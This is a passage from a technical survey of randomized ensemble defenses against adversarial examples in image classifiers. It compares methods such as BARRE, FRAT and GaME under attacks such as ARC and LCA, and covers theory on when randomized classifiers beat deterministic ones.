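1. Train the first network with ordinary adversarial training (AT).
2. Start the next network as a copy of the latest one, add it to the mixture, and give all members equal probabilities.
3. For each batch of training images, run ten steps of PGD against the whole mixture, including the new member.
4. Adjust the new member to lower its loss on the perturbed images. Leave the earlier members unchanged.
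5. After every ten passes through the data, recompute the sampling probabilities.
6. After 100 passes, return to step 2, until the ensemble has the desired size.

For ensembles of two or three members, step 5 compares the few sets of probabilities that can be optimal. For larger ensembles, it runs ten rounds of Dbouk and Shanbhag's algorithm for finding the best probabilities.

The design follows from the risk of an even mixture of two members, $\tfrac12(R_1+R_2-u)$. Adversarial training keeps $R_1$ low. Copying the first network and attacking the copy during training keep $R_2$ low. Training the copy on perturbations that are effective against the mixture is meant to raise the useful share $u$.

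Step 5 can assign a new member zero weight, so in principle the mixture is always at least as robust as the first network alone. This holds only for the training images, and only if the attack in step 3 finds the worst perturbation for each of them.

The attack used in training is a version of PGD that averages the members' softmax outputs, although ARC is a stronger attack for testing mixtures. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared training with each attack on a pair of ResNet-20 networks. Training with ARC gave higher accuracy on unaltered images and much higher robust accuracy on the training images, but lower robust accuracy on the test images. They suspect that ARC's perturbations do not generalize well.

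Training an ensemble with BARRE takes more computation than training the same number of networks separately. Each PGD step needs a gradient from every member in the mixture so far. If the attacks in one AT run take 1 unit of computation, the attacks for a five-member BARRE ensemble take $1+2+3+4+5=15$ units, compared with 5 for five separate AT runs.

### Results under ARC

Dbouk and Shanbhag compared BARRE with two other ways to obtain ensemble members. The first was to run AT several times from different random starting points. The second was margin boosting, which Zhang and colleagues designed for averaged ensembles, but Dbouk and Shanbhag sampled from the members instead of averaging them. All the mixtures share the same first network, which is also the single-network baseline.

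The table gives robust accuracy in percent at the 8/255 budget. The mixtures have five members, or four for ResNet-18.

| Data set | Network | One AT network | Independent AT | Margin boosting | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 41.99 | 45.77 | 46.66 | 47.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV1 | 46.22 | 49.57 | 48.91 | 49.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 48.72 | 51.43 | 51.82 | 52.13 |
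| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 17.69 | 19.65 | 21.04 | 21.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV1 | 23.45 | 25.74 | 25.95 | 27.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 24.15 | 26.73 | 25.65 | 26.93 |

Every mixture beats the single network, but training the members independently accounts for most of BARRE's gain. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, independent training adds 3.8 points, and BARRE adds another 1.6. Across the six rows, independent training achieves between 56% and 93% of BARRE's improvement over a single network.

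The five independently trained ResNet-20 networks have nearly equal robust accuracy individually, from 41.9% to 42.3%. BARRE's members get steadily weaker, from 41.99% for the first to 37.01% for the fifth. Yet the BARRE mixture is 7.5 points more robust than its average member, compared with 3.7 points for the independent mixture. BARRE's members have more distinct weaknesses, which more than makes up for their lower individual robustness.

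The remaining advantage over independent training is small and depends on the attack. On MobileNetV1 and CIFAR-10, BARRE leads by 0.3 points in the table, but the independent mixture leads by 0.8 under the averaged-loss attack. The 0.3-point difference could also be due to chance, because the five independently trained MobileNetV1 networks differ from one another by up to 0.6 points.

The figures in the table come from a modified ARC that visits the members in random order. When the members have equal probabilities, the original ARC's order is arbitrary, and always using the same one favors some members over others. Randomizing the order lowered the measured accuracy of these CIFAR-10 mixtures by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Such a large effect from a change of order suggests that ARC was still missing many perturbations.

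### The same mixtures under LCA

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues later tested the published BARRE networks with LCA, an attack that builds a group of ensemble members that one perturbation can fool. They also trained two margin-boosted mixtures. The table gives accuracy in percent for mixtures of five networks. The attacks had a budget of 0.03.

| Mixture | No attack | Averaged loss | ARC | LCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
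| BARRE, ResNet-20 | 76.3 | 50.6 | 49.9 | 46.1 |
| Margin boosting, ResNet-20 | 73.7 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 41.5 |
| Margin boosting, ResNet-18 | 81.3 | 47.1 | 51.4 | 46.5 |

BARRE's accuracy was 3.8 points lower under LCA than under ARC, while that of the margin-boosted mixtures was about 5 points lower. BARRE's drop was the smallest of any robustly trained mixture in the study. BARRE also remained more accurate than the five-member AT mixture, which had 42.7% accuracy under LCA, but that mixture was trained with another group's code, so the difference may not be due to BARRE.

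Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that a mixture's robustness depends largely on its members' robustness and often only matches a single model's. They give the example of the five-member BARRE mixture, which they say is about as robust as a single ResNet-20 in Dbouk and Shanbhag's earlier paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. That network had 45.66% accuracy, close to BARRE's 46.1% under LCA. The BARRE paper's own baseline is lower, at 41.99%, and comparing BARRE with it would show a clear gain.

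The two baselines differ mostly because they were measured with different attacks. The earlier paper measured 45.66% accuracy with PGD, but the same network fell to 42.36% under ARC, the attack the BARRE paper used for its 41.99%. The two single networks are therefore nearly equal under the same attack, and 45.66% is the wrong baseline for a mixture's accuracy under LCA.

The budgets also differ, because 8/255 is about 0.0314 and LCA's tests used 0.03. BARRE's accuracy under LCA falls from 66.2% at a budget of 0.01 to 46.1% at 0.03, or about one point for every 0.001. Continuing that line to 8/255 gives an accuracy of

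$$46.1-1.0\cdot 1.4\approx 44.7$$

The same calculation for ARC predicts 48.6%, close to the 48.05% that Dbouk and Shanbhag measured at 8/255 with the original ARC. By this estimate, BARRE is two to three percentage points more robust than its own first network, about half the 5.4-point gain reported in the BARRE paper. The estimate is rough because the mixture was attacked with LCA and the single network with ARC.

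A direct comparison would settle the question without new training, because BARRE's first member is the single-network baseline. An evaluator could attack that network and the full mixture on the same images with the same budget. Both should face several attacks, and those on the mixture should include LCA with restarts and different member orders. For the single network, LCA becomes PGD on the gap between the true label's score and the highest score among the wrong labels, and AutoAttack would provide a further check.

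Repeating the test on several independently trained BARRE ensembles would show how much the result varies. Adding the independent AT mixtures from the BARRE paper would show whether any of the gain requires BARRE. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues did not compare mixtures with a single network in their own tests, so their results do not establish that mixtures only match one.

### The saving at inference

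Even if it were no more robust, a randomized ensemble would need less computation than an averaged one, because it runs only one member per input. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared BARRE with margin-boosted ensembles that average their members' outputs. The table gives robust accuracy under ARC and millions of arithmetic operations per image for four-member ensembles on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Averaged: robust accuracy | Averaged: cost | BARRE: robust accuracy | BARRE: cost |
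|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 46.34 | 324 | 46.44 | 81 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.36 | 1,200 | 49.38 | 312 |
| ResNet-18 | 52.15 | 4,400 | 52.13 | 1,100 |

With four members, BARRE matches the robust accuracy of averaged ensembles using a quarter of the computation. With two or three members, it saves half or two-thirds of the computation, respectively, but its robust accuracy is 0.2 to 0.7 points lower. On unaltered images, averaged ensembles of four are 0.6 to 1.5 points more accurate than BARRE. Both designs have to store every member, so BARRE doesn't reduce storage.

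LCA weakens this argument because ARC may not be equally strong against the two designs. Against a mixture, ARC has to find a perturbation that works on several members separately, and LCA shows that it often fails. An averaged ensemble is a single deterministic classifier, so ARC doesn't have this difficulty. If LCA lowered the accuracy of the four-member ResNet-20 mixture by 2.7 points, as the estimate above implies for five members, the averaged ensemble would be more robust by a similar margin. A stronger attack might lower the averaged ensemble's accuracy too, but the BARRE paper tested that ensemble only with ARC.

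The comparison with a larger single network is just as sensitive. Five MobileNetV1 networks trained with BARRE have 49.91% accuracy under ARC, slightly more than the 48.72% of one adversarially trained ResNet-18, which takes more than three times as much computation per image. A drop of 2.7 points would make the mixture less robust than the ResNet-18, though it would still take much less computation.

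### Fully randomized adversarial training

BARRE fixes each member before training the next. In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead train all members at once, aiming for the mixed equilibrium that Meunier and colleagues had proved exists. Their method, Fully Randomized Adversarial Training (FRAT), lets the attacker randomize as well.

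At each step, FRAT perturbs a batch of images, adjusts every network to lower its loss on them, and then updates the sampling probabilities:

$$\alpha_j\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\alpha_j\,e^{-\eta\,g_j}}{\sum_k \alpha_k\,e^{-\eta\,g_k}}$$

Here $g_j$ is the average loss of member $j$ on the perturbed images and $\eta$ is a step size. In the earlier example of two equally likely members with losses of 0.8 and 0.4, the new probabilities are 0.49 and 0.51, compared with 0.48 and 0.52 under Meunier and colleagues' rule.

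The attacker in FRAT does not look for a single worst perturbation. For each image, it draws one at random, with probability density proportional to

$$e^{\,\bar\ell(\delta)/\beta}$$

where $\bar\ell(\delta)$ is the mixture's average loss under perturbation $\delta$. When $\beta$ is small, nearly all the draws have a loss close to the maximum. In practice, the attacker takes ten PGD steps and adds a little random noise to each.

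Xie and colleagues prove that an idealized version of FRAT approaches an equilibrium, with an error roughly proportional to $1/T$ after training time $T$. The idealized defender starts with infinitely many networks, spread over the whole space of possible parameters. To get this rate, the speed at which the networks change must shrink like $1/T^2$, so they hardly change during training. The defender improves by shifting probability toward networks that were good from the start. The practical algorithm has two to four networks and relies on changing them, so the theorem is weak evidence for it. Also, the equilibrium is defined by the average loss, which can be high at perturbations that fool none of the networks.

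The CIFAR tests used ResNet-18 networks and largely followed Meunier and colleagues' setup. The attack was again AutoPGD with two surrogate losses, cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, where ATM is Meunier and colleagues' training method.

| Method | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, both losses | CIFAR-100, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
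| AT, one network | 49.7 | 47.6 | 23.2 |
| BAT, two networks | 53.3 | 45.0 | 22.5 |
| ATM, four networks | 50.4 | 47.3 | 24.2 |
| FRAT, two networks | 50.9 | 48.5 | 23.9 |
| FRAT, four networks | 52.1 | 49.4 | 25.5 |

BAT is the most robust method when the attacker uses only cross-entropy and the least robust when the attacker uses both losses. This confirms, with an attack unrelated to ARC, that BAT does not improve on AT.

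FRAT with four networks beat AT by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100. Each training step took 3.19 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.72 for AT. The tests did not include ARC, and LCA did not yet exist. In the BARRE paper, four independently trained ResNet-18 networks had 54.5% accuracy under the averaged-loss attack but 51.4% under ARC. AutoPGD with two losses is stronger than that averaged-loss attack, but it also searches for perturbations that raise the members' average loss, so it may overestimate robustness too. An overestimate of about two points would cancel FRAT's gain. Xie and colleagues also used robust accuracy on the test images to decide when to lower the learning rate, so the figures for all the methods may be slightly too high.

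### Mixing defenses that already exist

A defender can also skip training and mix networks that others have already trained. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) propose this approach, called GaME, in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*. Their CIFAR-10 collection has seven very different defenses, including adversarially trained networks, classifiers that apply random image transformations, and spiking networks, which process information as discrete pulses. They found that perturbations made for one defense often failed against the others.

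GaME first builds a table of accuracies $A_{jk}$ for each defense $j$ under each attack $k$ from a fixed list. The defender then chooses the sampling probabilities that maximize the accuracy under the most damaging attack on the list:

$$\max_{\alpha,\,r}\; r\quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_j \alpha_j A_{jk}\ge r\ \text{ for every attack } k$$

This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. For example, suppose two defenses have accuracies of 0.4 and 0.8 under attack 1, and 0.9 and 0.3 under attack 2. An even mixture has an accuracy of 0.6 under either attack, while the first defense alone guarantees only 0.4 and the second only 0.3. The defender may also draw several defenses at a time and combine their outputs by vote. Each combination then gets its own row in the table.

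Rathbun and colleagues report 63% robust accuracy for GaME on CIFAR-10, compared with 45% for the best single defense. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the figures are 24.5% and 11%. These gains are far larger than BARRE's, but they were measured against a weaker attacker, who must use one attack from the list for all images rather than the most damaging one for each image.

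In the journal version of the paper, Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2025) add a stronger defense, a WideResNet trained partly on images from a diffusion model, which has 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They report that GaME is 18 percentage points more robust than this network on CIFAR-10 and 27 points more robust than the best single defense on Tiny ImageNet, and they state that both gains are for non-adaptive attacks. Each of the 64 attacks on the CIFAR-10 list targets one or two defenses, because the attack for several defenses did not scale well beyond two, and none targets the final mixture.

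These gains also come from a version of GaME that can reject an input as adversarial when the vote is tied. A rejected attack counts as a success for the defender, so the figure does not measure how often the system gives the right label. Without rejection, the benefit on Tiny ImageNet was much smaller. The best mixture averaged 49.3% across clean and robust accuracy, compared with 47.25% for the WideResNet alone.

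The journal version also introduces Ada-GaME, which assumes an attacker who picks the best attack on the list for each image and knows the sampling probabilities. The defender minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_k\Big[1-\sum_j \alpha_j A^{(i)}_{jk}\Big]$$

where $A^{(i)}_{jk}$ is the probability that defense $j$ labels image $i$ correctly under attack $k$. This is the adversarial risk with the maximum taken over a short list of perturbations instead of all allowed ones, so it can only underestimate the true risk.

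Against this attacker on CIFAR-10, the average of clean and robust accuracy was 76% for the best optimized mixture with rejection and at most 57.55% for drawing defenses with equal probability. On Tiny ImageNet, the scores were 46.75% and 38.05%, but without rejection the optimized probabilities did worse than equal ones.

Mahmood and colleagues leave single defenses out of this test because, they say, researchers do not usually evaluate them against such an attacker. Under the weaker attacker, the WideResNet alone had scored about 83% on CIFAR-10 and 47.25% on Tiny ImageNet, more than the best mixture scored under the stronger one. Choosing among attacks for each image would lower the WideResNet's scores too, but perhaps not by much, since most attacks on the list target other defenses. On CIFAR-10, the defender might therefore do better with the WideResNet alone. The test set also has only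 200 images, so a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

### Drawing several members for each input

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) combines sampling with averaging. It adds augmented data and then trains $t$ classifiers, each on a different subset of the input's features. For each input, it draws $k$ classifiers at random, adds their class probabilities, and returns the label with the highest total. The method is a randomized ensemble when $k=1$ and an averaged one when $k=t$. For values of $k$ in between, each possible group of $k$ classifiers acts as one member of a mixture, so drawing three classifiers from ten gives a mixture of 120 members.

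The method is meant to make an attacker get past several independently trained decision boundaries, but separately trained classifiers can still share weaknesses, as the small gains from independent AT show. Summing probabilities can also let one confident but wrong classifier outweigh the others. In Mahmood and colleagues' tests on Tiny ImageNet, a system that drew defenses with equal probability and summed their outputs had 26% robust accuracy when it drew one defense and 18% when it used all five. They suggest that attackers could easily shift the total through the more fragile defenses.

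## Whether a deterministic classifier can do as well

The experiments on BARRE and similar methods compare mixtures with their own members or with other trained networks. A mixture that does better than these might still do worse than an untested deterministic classifier, perhaps one built from the same members. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that with two classes, for any mixture, some deterministic classifier does at least as well. With three or more classes, there are data on which the best mixture does better than every deterministic classifier.

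### Beating every classifier in a base set

Suppose a defender draws members from a base set, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of one architecture. For a given input, let $v$ be the total probability of the members that an attacker can fool individually, and let $m$ be the highest total probability of members that a single perturbation can fool. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call $v-m$ the matching penny gap. In matching pennies with an even mixture, $v$ is 1 and $m$ is 1/2.

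The mixture's error on the input is $m$, and the average of $v$ over all inputs is the members' average risk. Therefore

$$R(f_\alpha)=\sum_i\alpha_i R(f_i)-\mathbb{E}[v-m]$$

The mixture has lower risk than every classifier in the base set exactly when its average matching penny gap exceeds the difference between its members' average risk and the lowest risk in the base set. For an even mixture of two members, the average gap is half the useful share, so the condition reduces to Dbouk and Shanbhag's. The new formula also covers infinite mixtures, such as classifiers that add random noise to the input.

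The gap is always zero for two-class classifiers with nested decision regions, such as classifiers that apply different cutoffs to the same score. If the attacker can fool two of them separately, the perturbation that fools the more robust one also fools the other, so mixing them never helps.

Linear classifiers are not nested in general, and mixing them can help. In one example, half of the data is a positive point at $(0,1)$, and the rest is split equally between negative points at $(-2.7,1.1)$, $(2.7,1.1)$ and $(0,-2)$. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. The best linear classifiers are robust on the positive point and one negative point, for a risk of 1/3. Two of them are mirror images, one robust on the upper left negative point and the other on the upper right. At the lower negative point, the attacker can fool either of them but not both at once. An even mixture of these two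 therefore fails half the time on each negative point, for a risk of 1/4.

### Thresholding a two-class mixture

The two classes are 0 and 1, and $h(x)$ is the probability that the mixture outputs 1 on input $x$. For each level $t$ between 0 and 1, the deterministic threshold classifier $h^t$ outputs 1 when $h(x)>t$ and 0 otherwise.

For an input in class 0, the attacker looks for the perturbation that makes $h$ as large as possible. If the highest value within reach is 0.7, the mixture's error is 0.7. The same perturbation fools every threshold classifier with $t$ below 0.7, and no perturbation fools the others. The average error of the threshold classifiers is therefore also 0.7. For an input in class 1, the attacker makes $h$ as small as possible. If the lowest value is 0.4, the mixture's error is 0.6, and the attacker can fool the 60% of threshold classifiers with $t$ of at least 0.4.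 Averaging over all inputs gives

$$R(f_\alpha)=\int_0^1 R(h^t)\,dt$$

The mixture's risk is the average of the threshold classifiers' risks, so at least one threshold classifier has a risk no higher than the mixture's.

Drawing a threshold at random gives each answer with the same probability as drawing a member at random, so every two-class mixture is also a mixture of threshold classifiers. These threshold classifiers are nested, so mixing them cannot help.

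Gnecco Heredia and colleagues follow the same steps in their proof, treating the two classes separately and then combining them. They prove the equality for every finite mixture. For probabilistic classifiers in general, they prove only that the risk is at least the average over thresholds, which is enough for the conclusion.

In an even mixture of two members, $h$ can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, so there are two threshold classifiers. The one for $t<1/2$ answers 1 if either member does, and the one for $t\ge 1/2$ answers 1 only if both do. The mixture's risk is the average of the two classifiers' risks. The table shows this for the four points in the plane and for Meunier and colleagues' example on a line.

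| Example | Each member | Even mixture | "Either" rule | "Both" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four points in the plane | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Points on a line | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the plane, the "both" rule labels an input positive only in the wedge where the two members' positive regions overlap. The wedge contains every allowed perturbation of the positive point and none of those of the negative points, so the rule makes no errors. The mixture does better than any single linear classifier but worse than the "both" rule, which combines two of them. On the line, the two members never label the same input positive, so the "both" rule labels every input negative.

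With $M$ equally likely members, the threshold classifiers are the $M$ rules of the form "answer 1 if at least $k$ members do". Unequal probabilities lead to weighted votes. For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the mixture's risk is

$$0.2\,R_{\text{either}}+0.6\,R(f_1)+0.2\,R_{\text{both}}$$

If a two-class mixture with these weights beats its first member, at least one of the two rules does even better.

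The best threshold is not always a majority vote. Suppose an attacker can fool any two of three equally likely members on a class 0 input, but not all three. The mixture's error on that input is 2/3. The attack defeats a majority vote but not a rule that answers 1 only if all three members do. That rule makes class 1 inputs easier to attack, so the best threshold depends on the data.

These rules count labels and don't use scores, so the theorem is consistent with Dbouk and Shanbhag's example, in which averaging scores does worse than every random mixture.

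### Reconciling the result with Pinot and colleagues' theorem

A threshold classifier's positive region is a union of intersections of its members' positive regions. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that mixing offers no advantage if the base set contains every classifier that such unions and intersections produce. Linear classifiers fail this condition because two half-planes can intersect in a wedge, which is not the positive region of any linear classifier.

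In Pinot and colleagues' game, combining two classifiers by the "either" rule or the "both" rule gives another allowed classifier. Each classifier returns the sign of a continuous function, and the maximum and minimum of two continuous functions are also continuous. The sign of the maximum gives the "either" rule, and the sign of the minimum gives the "both" rule. Therefore, without a penalty on the attacker, no finite mixture of these classifiers can have a risk below the lowest that single ones can approach. When the attacker is penalized, however, Pinot and colleagues prove that for any given classifier, some mixture does better.

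The threshold argument fails under the penalty because an attacker facing a mixture incurs the penalty before knowing whether the attack will work. Suppose a perturbation raises a mixture's error on an input from 0 to $g$, and the penalty for moving the input is $\lambda$. Against the mixture, the attacker gains $g-\lambda$, or nothing if it is better to leave the input alone. Against a known threshold classifier, the attacker can tell in advance whether the perturbation will work and moves the input only if it will, so the average gain over all thresholds is $g(1-\lambda)$.

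| Increase in error $g$ | Penalty $\lambda$ | Payoff against the mixture | Average payoff against threshold classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |

In the second row, the mixture makes as many errors as the threshold classifiers do on average, but the attacker incurs the penalty more often. In the third row, the attacker stops attacking and the mixture makes fewer errors. When perturbations carry no penalty, as in the first row, the mixture has no such advantage.

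In practice, whether a deterministic classifier can do as well also depends on which classifiers are allowed. The set of networks of a fixed size may not include the "either" and "both" combinations of its members, so a mixture can beat every network of that size even when the attacker faces no penalty.

### Three classes

With three classes, a mixture assigns three probabilities to each point. The attacker can lower the true class's probability by raising either of the others, so a single threshold no longer describes the choice.

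García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023) found a simple case where randomization is necessary, as did Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) independently in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*. Three equally common inputs belong to different classes. Each pair of the balls of allowed perturbations around them overlaps, but no point lies in all three.

A deterministic classifier must give a single label at a point where two balls overlap, so it cannot be robust on both inputs. Since every pair of balls overlaps, it can be robust on at most one of the three inputs, so its risk is at least 2/3.

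A randomized classifier can choose each of the two possible classes half the time where two balls overlap, and always give the correct class in the rest of each ball. Under the worst perturbation, it is right half the time on every input, so its risk is 1/2. No classifier can do better. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the probabilities of being right on the three inputs under attack, each pair sums to at most 1 because the two balls overlap. Adding the three constraints gives $q_1+q_2+q_3\le 3/2$, so their average is at most 1/2.

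The randomized classifier is also a mixture of deterministic ones. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues build it from six members, one for each way of ranking the three classes. Each member gives a point the highest-ranked class whose ball contains it. Each member has a risk of 2/3 on its own, because only its top-ranked class is safe. For each input, the attacker can fool four of the six members using different perturbations, but no single perturbation fools more than three. The matching penny gap is therefore $4/6-3/6=1/6$, and the mixture's risk is 1/2 instead of 2/3.

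The example works only for a narrow range of budgets. If the three inputs are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, their $\ell_2$ balls first meet in pairs at $\epsilon=0.5$, and at $\epsilon=1/\sqrt3\approx0.577$ all three meet in the center. From that budget up, $q_1+q_2+q_3$ can be at most 1, so randomizing no longer helps. It also doesn't help if one input has at least half of the total probability, because always answering with that input's class is optimal.

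### Conflict graphs and set packing

In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to any finite list of labeled inputs. Two inputs are in conflict if they belong to different classes and their balls overlap. The conflict graph has a dot for each input and a line between each conflicting pair. The conflict hypergraph also includes each larger group of inputs from different classes whose balls have a point in common.

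Let $p_i$ be the probability of input $i$, and $q_i$ the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst perturbation. The highest possible robust accuracy is

$$\max_q\;\sum_i p_i q_i\quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{i\in e}q_i\le 1\ \text{ for every recorded group } e$$

The constraint holds because the label probabilities at a shared point cannot add up to more than 1. The defender can also achieve any values of $q$ that satisfy the constraints. At each point, they give each class the largest $q_i$ among the inputs of that class whose balls contain the point, and assign any remaining probability to an arbitrary class.

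For a deterministic classifier, every $q_i$ must be 0 or 1, so the task is to choose inputs with as much total probability as possible, no two of them in conflict. This is the set packing problem, which is NP-hard. The problem becomes a linear program for a randomized classifier, because $q_i$ can then take any value from 0 to 1. Dai and colleagues derived this program to calculate the lowest risk that any classifier can achieve on a data set. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues study when mixing helps using the difference between the two optimal values, which they call the randomization gap.

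Suppose five equally common inputs from different classes form a ring, and each input's perturbation ball overlaps only those of its two neighbors. A deterministic classifier can be robust on at most two of the five inputs, so its risk is at least 3/5, while a randomized one can be right half the time on each, for a risk of 1/2.

They prove that the gap can be positive only if the inputs contain at least one of the following structures:

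- **An odd hole:** a ring of five or more inputs, odd in number, in which each conflicts only with its two neighbors.
- **An odd anti-hole:** the reverse arrangement, in which each input conflicts with all the others in the ring except its two neighbors.
- **An uncovered clique:** a group of inputs that all conflict with one another but whose balls share no common point.

The ring of five is an odd hole, and the three-ball example is an uncovered clique. If none of these structures is present, the linear program has an optimal solution in which every $q_i$ is 0 or 1, so the best deterministic classifier does as well as any randomized one. This gives another proof of the two-class result for finite data. With two classes, conflicts only join inputs of opposite classes, so there can be no ring with an odd number of inputs and no group of three in mutual conflict.

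A problem can have one of the structures and still have no gap. If the probabilities in the three-ball example are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, always answering with the first class is optimal. A computer can check for the three structures in polynomial time, but deciding whether the gap is at least a given size is co-NP-complete, so a fast general method for deciding this is unlikely to exist.

Uncovered cliques cannot occur under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which most experiments on mixtures use. The balls under this norm are axis-aligned boxes, and if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a common point. Odd holes and odd anti-holes can still occur.

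The gap can be large on artificial data. In one example, there is one input from each of $K$ classes, all equally far apart, and the $\ell_2$ budget is set so that the balls around the inputs just touch in pairs. A deterministic classifier can be robust on only one input, while a randomized one is right half the time on each. The gap is $\tfrac12-\tfrac1K$, or 40 percentage points with ten classes. For $\ell_\infty$ and other norms, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use large graphs without triangles to construct data where the gap can also be made as close to 1/2 as desired.

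### Conflicts in image data

At the budgets used in practice, conflicts between images seem to be very rare. Dai and colleagues bounded the lowest possible risk under the $\ell_2$ norm for the training images of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The full linear program was too large to solve with ten classes, so they included only groups of up to four images, which gave a lower bound on the risk of any classifier. They obtained an upper bound on the risk of the best deterministic classifier with a fast method that guarantees a certain amount of non-conflicting data.

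The two limits are nearly equal at small budgets, so the authors expect little difference between deterministic and randomized classifiers there. The upper limit starts to rise sharply only at a budget of about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. Tests of CIFAR-10 defenses typically use $\ell_2$ budgets below 1.

For CIFAR-10, the lowest possible risk is 0 at budgets of 1 and 2, which means that no two training images are in conflict. This also settles the matter for the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so changing each by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of

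$$\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$$

which is less than 2. Any two images in conflict at the $\ell_\infty$ budget would also be in conflict at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2. The training images therefore contain none of the three structures, and some deterministic classifier is robust on all of them.

A training set is only a sample, and more images can create new conflicts. For three MNIST digits at a budget of 3, the lowest possible risk rose from 8.8% with 1,000 images per digit to 11.0% with the full training set. But that budget is unusually large. If no allowed perturbation changes an image's true label, even the set of all possible images has no conflicts.

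At larger budgets, the optimal solutions for MNIST give many images a probability of about 1/2 of being labeled correctly, as in the three-ball example, so randomization might help. But large groups can be numerous without affecting the lower limit. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, including about 3 million groups of three images and 10 million groups of four did not change it.

### Training and running a deterministic alternative

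A better deterministic classifier is of little use to a defender who cannot train it. Dai and colleagues trained a large network on three CIFAR-10 classes with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Its error under attack on the training images was about 60% at an attack budget where the lowest possible error is close to 0. Larger networks helped mainly at the smallest budget tested. Removing the images that even an optimal classifier could not reliably get right did not help, and at a budget of 3 the error rose from 57% to 64%.

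The best mixture of networks that people can train might therefore beat the best single network they can train, even on data without a randomization gap. If BARRE's small gains over a single network are real, they must be of this kind, because they occur at a budget where the CIFAR-10 training images have no conflicts.

This objection has a strong reply when there are only two classes. The threshold classifiers are built from the mixture's own members, so the defender trains nothing new and only has to choose how many votes to require. Choosing well requires a reliable attack, since a weak one could make the wrong threshold look best.

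With more classes, voting still gives a guarantee, but a weaker one. Suppose the defender returns the label that has more than half of the total sampling probability, or an arbitrary label if there is none. This rule is robust on every input where the mixture's error under the worst perturbation is below 1/2. On each remaining input that error is at least 1/2, so the share of such inputs is at most twice the mixture's adversarial risk. A mixture with a risk of 5% thus yields a deterministic classifier with a risk of at most 10%. The CIFAR-10 mixtures discussed earlier have a risk of around 50% or higher, so the bound is around 100% or higher and guarantees little or nothing.

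The objection that a deterministic classifier takes more compute to run is harder to answer. Under the "either" and "both" rules, running the first member is sometimes enough, but larger votes usually require running several, while a mixture always runs just one. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues leave open how much more complex the threshold classifiers are than the base set.

For defenses that add random noise, the cost can be much higher. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a way to make such a classifier deterministic, so that it always gives the same input the same label. The defender draws $n$ noise samples in advance, runs the classifier with each of them on every input, and returns the majority label. The guarantee requires $n$ to grow with the logarithm of the number of possible perturbations. At the 8/255 budget, each of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image can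 take up to 17 whole-number values, and

$$\ln\big(17^{3072}\big)\approx 8{,}700$$

so the theory calls for thousands of runs per image, up to a constant factor. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

For two-class problems, the remaining argument for a mixture is therefore that it needs less computation, as measured for BARRE. A fair test would give the deterministic alternative the same computation per input as the mixture, and the threshold theorem does not establish which would do better.

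## Repeated attempts, limited access and the testing of randomized defenses

Adversarial risk assumes that the attacker gets one try at each input, against a member that the system has yet to draw. Many real attackers get more. A spammer can send the same message again and again, and needs only one copy to get through. If the system draws a new member each time and a perturbation succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $k$ tries is

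$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a perturbation has probability $p=0.5$ of fooling the defense on each independent try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in five tries is 97%. Retrying a failed perturbation doesn't help against a deterministic classifier, because the result is the same every time.

### How extra tries change the value of mixing

The draws are independent, so a failed attempt gives no information about the next draw. A white-box attacker's best plan is to keep submitting the perturbation with the highest expected error. Given enough attempts, this succeeds on every input where the attacker can fool at least one member. The mixture's risk therefore approaches the share of such inputs, which is at least the risk of its weakest member.

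In the earlier example of two members with risks of 0.54 and 0.56, an even mixture lowered the risk to 0.50. One perturbation fools both members on 40% of the inputs. On another 20%, the attacker can fool only one member at a time, so each try succeeds half the time. The risk after $k$ tries is

$$0.40+0.20\,(1-2^{-k})$$

| Tries | Member 1 alone | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
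| 2 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Unlimited | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The second try eliminates the entire gain. BAT does much worse because its second member has almost no protection and the system draws it 20% of the time. Even where the first member is robust, an attacker who targets the second member has an 89% chance of succeeding within ten tries.

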